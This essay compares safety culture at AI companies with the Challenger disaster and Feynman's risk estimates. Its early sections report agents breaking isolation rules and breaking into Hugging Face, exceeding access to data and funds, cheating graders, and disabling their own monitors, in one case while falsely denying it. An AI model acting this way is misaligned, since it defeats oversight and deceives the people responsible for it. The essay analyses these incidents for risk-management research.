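OpenAI meant many of its agents to work without internet access or contact with one another in the training runs and tests that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents breaking both rules. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a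 shared internal service. The security team repaired it and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

Up to that point the story resembles the O-ring case, in that an unexpected fault was repaired locally and work resumed. It is also better evidence of structural secrecy than anything in Barkett and colleagues' paper, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' improvised message board, which another team had seen weeks before. But nobody is known to have declared the rule-breaking acceptable, whereas Thiokol and Marshall accepted the O-ring fault in writing. The staff seem to have misjudged what they saw. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" it should have responded earlier. A fair judgment of the decision on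 27 June would depend on how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training and began requiring monitors of models' written reasoning in all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It had not been using these monitors on the tests involved in the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

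Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity when the most serious alarms go off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Thiokol's engineers had expected before the Challenger launch. Barkett and colleagues recommend the same principle for releases, so that each new stage requires positive evidence of safety.

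OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the request to 7 to 13 July. Those dates include the break-in but not the late-May sightings or the 27 June alarm, when staff were deciding what to tolerate. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of whether the misbehaviour was normalized.

OpenAI's disclosures have been uneven. Earlier in 2026 its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, which the public learned from outsiders in September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already reported. This is the closest example of normalization in the 2026 record. Thiokol and Marshall also treated new O-ring damage as a type they already understood,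 and Barkett and colleagues specifically warn against treating odd behaviour as part of an existing category of risk.

Within weeks, though, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such cases and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep a case to itself. No American law required disclosure at the time, although the European Union's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, generally 15 days and two days for the most severe (Fortune).

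By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The standard is clear enough in both cases because nobody had authorised either action. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned of three of the four latest cases only in August or September.

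That delay reflects worse on OpenAI's monitoring than on its willingness to act, because staff cannot get used to a fault they have not seen. The automated graders are a greater concern. OpenAI uses AI models to score other models' work during training, and in the hospital-data case a grader marked some of the offending answers as correct. When a grader rewards cheating, training makes the cheating more common, even if everyone at the company would have objected to it. Vaughan's theory does not cover this, because it describes how people change their minds. OpenAI says it has since improved the grading, cut off live internet access during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that work.

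### Agents that weakened their monitors

Better monitoring does not help if agents turn it off. On 3 October an OpenAI agent disabled security alerts while repairing a testing system, apparently after being told not to send messages on the office chat application. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October and said it had seen several others in which agents started software with monitoring turned off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

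There is no sign that OpenAI relaxed its monitoring requirement afterwards, and it disclosed the two cases in about two weeks, far faster than most of the earlier ones. It is troubling, though, that the failures affected the safeguard it had strengthened after July. Adding a check does not necessarily make a system safer. The leak test on the shuttle's joints, for example, probably made the O-ring damage worse.

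The Korea Times reports that OpenAI had not yet found a satisfying explanation or determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. AI companies often use mild names for such faults, such as "overeager" for an agent that works around a restriction and "reward hacking" for cheating on a task. These terms can be accurate, since an agent that breaks a rule to finish its job differs from one that is trying to escape control. But they become dangerous when people decide to continue because the fault has a familiar name. Thiokol's description "not desirable" but "acceptable" had this effect in 1985.

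Stopping work for every such fault is not practical either, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested cheated at least some of the time on its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs. A company needs to say in advance how often, or how seriously, a model may misbehave before work stops. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this for the most severe alarms, and its incident list marks some cases as "critical". Without such a limit, people can come to accept a rate of 12.6 per cent just because the previous model's was similar.

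Counting published incidents will not settle whether this has happened. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by an outside evaluator, includes 24 cases from public documents, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's own safety reports. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave. Public disclosure is evidence against normalization, because an organisation that no longer sees a fault as a fault has little reason to announce it. It is not decisive, though, since NASA kept flying the shuttle after its headquarters received a detailed history of the O-ring erosion in August 1985.

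### What would distinguish learning from drift

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can show conditions at AI companies are consistent with normalization but cannot prove it, because the full record of a drift towards disaster exists only after the disaster. They also admit that the same resignations and policy changes would fit companies that are learning in difficult circumstances.

They also accept that model faults are harder to define than seal erosion, which engineers could measure in thousandths of an inch. They think this makes the danger greater, because people can't correct faults they can't see. It also makes their own claim harder to establish, since it is difficult to show that anyone has departed from an unclear standard. The Hugging Face case is useful partly because the rules against internet access and contact between agents were clear.

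AI companies also differ from NASA and Boeing in that they know far more about these dangers than either did at a similar stage, and employ many people to study them. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they grant that this is easier to assert than to verify. Challenger gives their argument some support, since several Thiokol engineers understood the danger well but could not stop the launch.

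The choice of cases is a separate problem. Barkett and colleagues picked their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Suppose that 100 organisations let their standards slip and three of them suffer a disaster. Someone who studied only those three would find drift every time and learn nothing about the other 97. Barkett and colleagues also cite as support a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies in five industries, which found signs of normalization in every one. But if drift is that common, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

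Their most useful proposal is to collect every version of a company's safety framework and date each change. If the company is learning, changes should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an obvious candidate. In the September 2023 version, the company promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training. It dropped that promise in the October 2024 revision, though it still planned procedures for a pause. Anthropic described the revision as more flexible and informed by a year of using the policy. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under the ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

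The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe, and that no company could implement the most demanding safeguards alone. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

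All three changes loosened a commitment, as we would expect from normalization. The timing is less clear. Anthropic attributed the 2024 revision to its own experience, which sounds like learning, but a company can also weaken a rule because it has found the rule awkward. The obvious trigger in 2025 was Anthropic's own approaching release, a kind of trigger the test does not cover. Only the 2026 change clearly fits the second pattern, because Anthropic itself cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason.

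Even that change fits Vaughan's account poorly. NASA's managers came to believe that the joint was acceptable, whereas Anthropic did not claim that the danger had shrunk and openly argued that stopping alone would not reduce it. The argument may be self-serving, but the change was a deliberate choice, closer to the calculated risk that Vaughan rejected as an explanation of Challenger. The test needs a third category for companies that knowingly lower a standard and say why.

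It also needs a fairer sample. Picking three revisions because they loosened something repeats the mistake of studying only disasters, and the February version removed one duty but added others. Dates alone will not show much, because AI companies now release models so often that almost any policy change falls within weeks of a rival's launch. Researchers would have to show that permissive changes cluster around those launches more than they would by chance. OpenAI's new rules are easier to classify, since they became stricter within weeks of a serious failure and dealt with what had gone wrong. They will face a harder test if they delay an important release and no further incident has occurred to justify them.

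## Feynman's failure rates and estimates of AI risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman found that people at NASA disagreed enormously about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have expected to lose about one shuttle in three centuries of daily launches. According to Motherboard, Rogers tried to persuade Feynman to soften his criticism, and Feynman threatened to resign if the Commission left it out.

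### Where the figures came from

The best evidence for the higher figure came from earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design errors that engineers had since fixed, which brought the rate for mature rockets to perhaps 1 in 50. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might lower the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

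NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The engineers also disagreed with one another. For the shuttle's main engines, NASA's managers again claimed a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman worked out his own figure from the engines' history. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission ran each engine for about 500 seconds, which put the risk at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not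 counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

Feynman was harshest about the O-rings. On the January 1985 flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, an O-ring had failed only after a cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". In engineering, a safety factor of three means building a bridge, for example, to hold three times its expected load, in case of overloading or flawed materials. Feynman argued that if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge had no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing. The O-ring erosion was likewise a sign of trouble, and officials could not tell from it how much strength remained.

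The argument from past flights had a similar weakness. Feynman compared it to Russian roulette, where a safe first shot is "little comfort for the next". NASA also couldn't calculate its odds as a roulette player can, because O-ring erosion varied between flights and between joints for reasons nobody understood.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they barely communicated with their own engineers. He ended by asking NASA to be honest with the public, because "reality must take precedence over public relations, for nature cannot be fooled."

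### What the flight record could show

Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If each flight independently carries the same risk *p* of loss, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The table applies this reasoning to the record at three points in the programme.

| Record | If the true loss rate is 1 in 100 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
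| No loss in 24 flights | 79% | 99.98% |
| At least one loss in 25 flights | 22% | 0.025% |
| At least two losses in 135 flights | 39% | 0.00009% |

The 24 successes were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', so they did very little to show which figure was right. The highest loss rate compatible with that record at the 95 per cent level is about 12 per cent, which would produce 24 straight successes about one time in twenty. The accident was much stronger evidence, because a loss within 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

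The programme ended with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. That record is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 5 per cent, but not with 1 in 100,000. The rate probably changed as NASA redesigned parts after each accident. NASA's leaders had abandoned the 1 in 100,000 figure long before the programme ended. *The Improbability Scale* quotes Daniel Goldin, then NASA's administrator, as saying in October 2000 that the chance of a major failure was 1 in 200.

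Counting only losses also wastes information. Feynman pointed out that a vehicle with a real risk of about 1 per cent should show problems and near failures well before it crashes. The O-ring erosion was one such problem.

### Releases of changing models

The calculation assumes that every trial carries the same risk. AI releases do not fit that assumption, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not.

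In an invented example, the first in a series of models has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk doubles with each release. The company has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the first ten releases safely, but the eleventh carries a risk of about 10 per cent. Someone who looked only at the safe record would have no reason to treat the eleventh release differently from the first. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past releases as "precedent rather than proof", but the example shows that even as precedent they may be weak evidence that the next release is safe.

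Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) built its argument around Claude Opus 4 and extended the conclusion to Opus 4.1, which met its conditions for similarity, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still argues partly from history. One of its claims is that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That argument works only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models, since well-hidden misalignment would leave the same clean record as no misalignment at all. The company also argues from experiments, its training of the current models and direct tests of them, and it lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations.

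A model release provides more evidence than a shuttle flight in one way, because millions of people may use the model and common faults show up quickly. Wide use helps less with a catastrophe that depends on rare circumstances or on abilities that only a later model has. The AI record already includes near failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and counting them as successes would repeat NASA's mistake about the O-rings.

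### AI writers who use the appendix

Many writers on AI cite Challenger, but few use Feynman's appendix. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes his passage on erosion to argue that a poor understanding of a system is itself a source of risk. It proposes that developers should have to prove to regulators that their risks are below set thresholds. Its example threshold for a widespread loss of control over AI is 1 in 100,000, which is also the failure rate that NASA's managers claimed for the shuttle and could not support.

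Testing alone could not support a failure rate as low as NASA management's 1 in 100,000 for AI either. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials without a catastrophe, all on systems with the same risk. Wasil and colleagues therefore also ask for evidence about how a model works internally and how its developer trained it. They conceded in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen the case that a model is safe.

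In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses the appendix to ask how safe AI should be. He contrasts the two shuttle figures and suggests a much stricter standard based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. But he describes NASA's 1 in 100,000 as the level of risk that managers were aiming for, when Feynman reported it as their estimate of the actual risk. Feynman accused NASA of a similar confusion between targets and estimates.

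### Asking companies for a number

Two essays from 2025 draw on industrial risk management to make a demand similar to Feynman's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published both as their authors' views. One, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, is by someone who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. Refineries estimate the risk of an accident before and after safeguards, and the second figure, the residual risk, is the danger that managers are accepting. According to the essay, the highest annual risk that well-run refineries routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission.

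The essay compares these figures with a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 to 10 per cent. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. Five per cent is more than 16,000 times that limit. The author admits that the comparison is rough, since the survey figure covers a whole field rather than one project in one year and does not account for the benefits of AI. The author knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

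Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the safety frameworks of five companies. No framework stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how it would quantify that risk. Collman and colleagues acknowledge that any number would be partly a guess and that critics would attack it, but they want companies to publish one anyway so that others can see and dispute the reasoning.

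No company is known to have done so since. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies, and all got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the safeguards on its Astra model "sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm". The European Union's code of practice also accepts qualitative estimates instead of numbers, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

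Anthropic has gone further than most, but it also rates risk in words. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers learn that the risk rose but not by how much. Two steps in the company's argument are that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader could fairly take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the remaining risk is 0.4 per cent on the first reading and 0.004 per cent on the second, a hundredfold difference.

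Outside reviewers can test the reasoning even without numbers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low", and concluded that the company had not adequately supported the claim. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also for METR, assessed the August argument using only the report. Anthropic had the right to veto this second review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

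Numerical risk estimates can also be untrustworthy. The one NASA's managers gave did more harm than saying "we don't know" would have. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on the safety of particle colliders, explains that very small estimates deserve suspicion because the chance that the argument behind them is wrong is often much larger than the estimate. If there was even a 1 in 100 chance that the managers' reasoning was flawed, and the true loss rate in that case was 1 in 100, the overall risk was at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the 1 in 100,000 they claimed. A company that published a residual risk of one in a million would need to explain why its reasoning was so unlikely to be wrong.

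Difficulty is a weaker excuse for not estimating the risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that developers can already analyse residual risk by breaking a danger into steps, adding safeguards and deciding whether to accept what remains. People outside the companies have also given numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe from several AI risks at 10 per cent or more, even with practical safeguards. The survey defined a catastrophe as anything on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, but they show that it is possible to give a range.

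### Large estimates from insiders

The comparison with NASA fails on the size of the risk estimates, because some people at AI companies keep building despite estimating a large risk, while NASA's managers thought the risk was tiny when they launched. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He also said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

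The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. This is compatible with the 10 per cent estimate, which covers everything that anyone might build in the next ten years. In the invented series of releases above, the first model carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the first ten together carry about 10 per cent. Feynman found a contradiction at NASA because its engineers and managers gave figures a thousand times apart for the same vehicle.

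Neither of Feynman's explanations for the managers' figure fits Anthropic well. Its chief executive is at least as gloomy about the risk as his staff, and the company is not hiding the danger to raise money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company planned to warn investors of the danger as it prepared to sell shares. Such warnings also protect a company from lawsuits, so they are weaker evidence of candour than they seem. It is harder for Anthropic to justify continuing to build AI despite the danger than to defend its estimate of the risk.

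High estimates of AI risk also rest on much less evidence than the shuttle engineers' estimates did. The engineers could draw on thousands of rocket flights, hours of engine tests and damaged parts from earlier missions. Nobody has a comparable record for extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, said that anyone giving such a number "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

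Price thinks this difference is only one of degree, because nobody had run large statistical trials on Challenger either. He understates the engineers' evidence, since Ullian's count alone covered nearly 2,900 flights. But Price is right that people often have to choose before they have good probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. A guess of 10 per cent from well-informed people justifies looking hard for better evidence, even though it deserves less confidence than a measured failure rate.

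### Safe components and unsafe systems

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that good scores for a component do not make the whole system safe, because parts that each work as intended can still interact dangerously. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs on a test.) They also criticise multiplying the supposed failure rates of individual parts and then treating the tiny result as negligible. They see the same error at AI companies when people treat a model's benchmark scores, or a filter attached to it, as proof that the product is safe in use.

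Challenger only partly illustrates failures among working parts, because a component did fail. Kroll and colleagues mainly use the accident to show that people perceive risk poorly and that dissent without authority is weak. Their examples of failures among working parts are Chernobyl and computer security. OpenAI's agents are a closer example from AI, because a test of one agent alone could have missed the message board they shared.

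Large internet companies often give a service an "error budget", a fixed amount of failure it may have before engineers can delay new features. Kroll and colleagues argue that this works because leaders commit to the limit in advance and make it hard to override. A published estimate of residual AI risk would similarly matter more if exceeding a limit stopped a release.

However, they reject the focus on existential risk because they think it directs attention towards hypothetical inventions and narrow technical fixes, and away from the ways real systems harm people now.

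Price had answered a similar dismissal in 2023, when the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The heavier burden of proof therefore falls on those who would dismiss the risk, and they would need to be almost certain they were right. He also answered the objection that this reasoning would let any far-fetched catastrophe block progress, replying that the probabilities leading AI scientists give are far from tiny.

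Safety science strengthens this reply. Kroll and colleagues cite the aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood", meaning that the industry learned its rules from crashes. People could not learn from an extinction in this way, because nobody would survive it. And if a system can be unsafe even when its components are good, then a future model could be unsafe even though today's models behave well.

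Price's principle makes it hard to justify leaving the risk out altogether, but it does not show that the risk is 10 per cent, or that the technical work Kroll and colleagues criticise would reduce it. Price wants researchers to study present and future dangers together, and at least one remedy would address both. Kroll and colleagues complain that safety reviews at AI companies lack the power to veto a release, and a reviewer with that power could block a release over either kind of danger.
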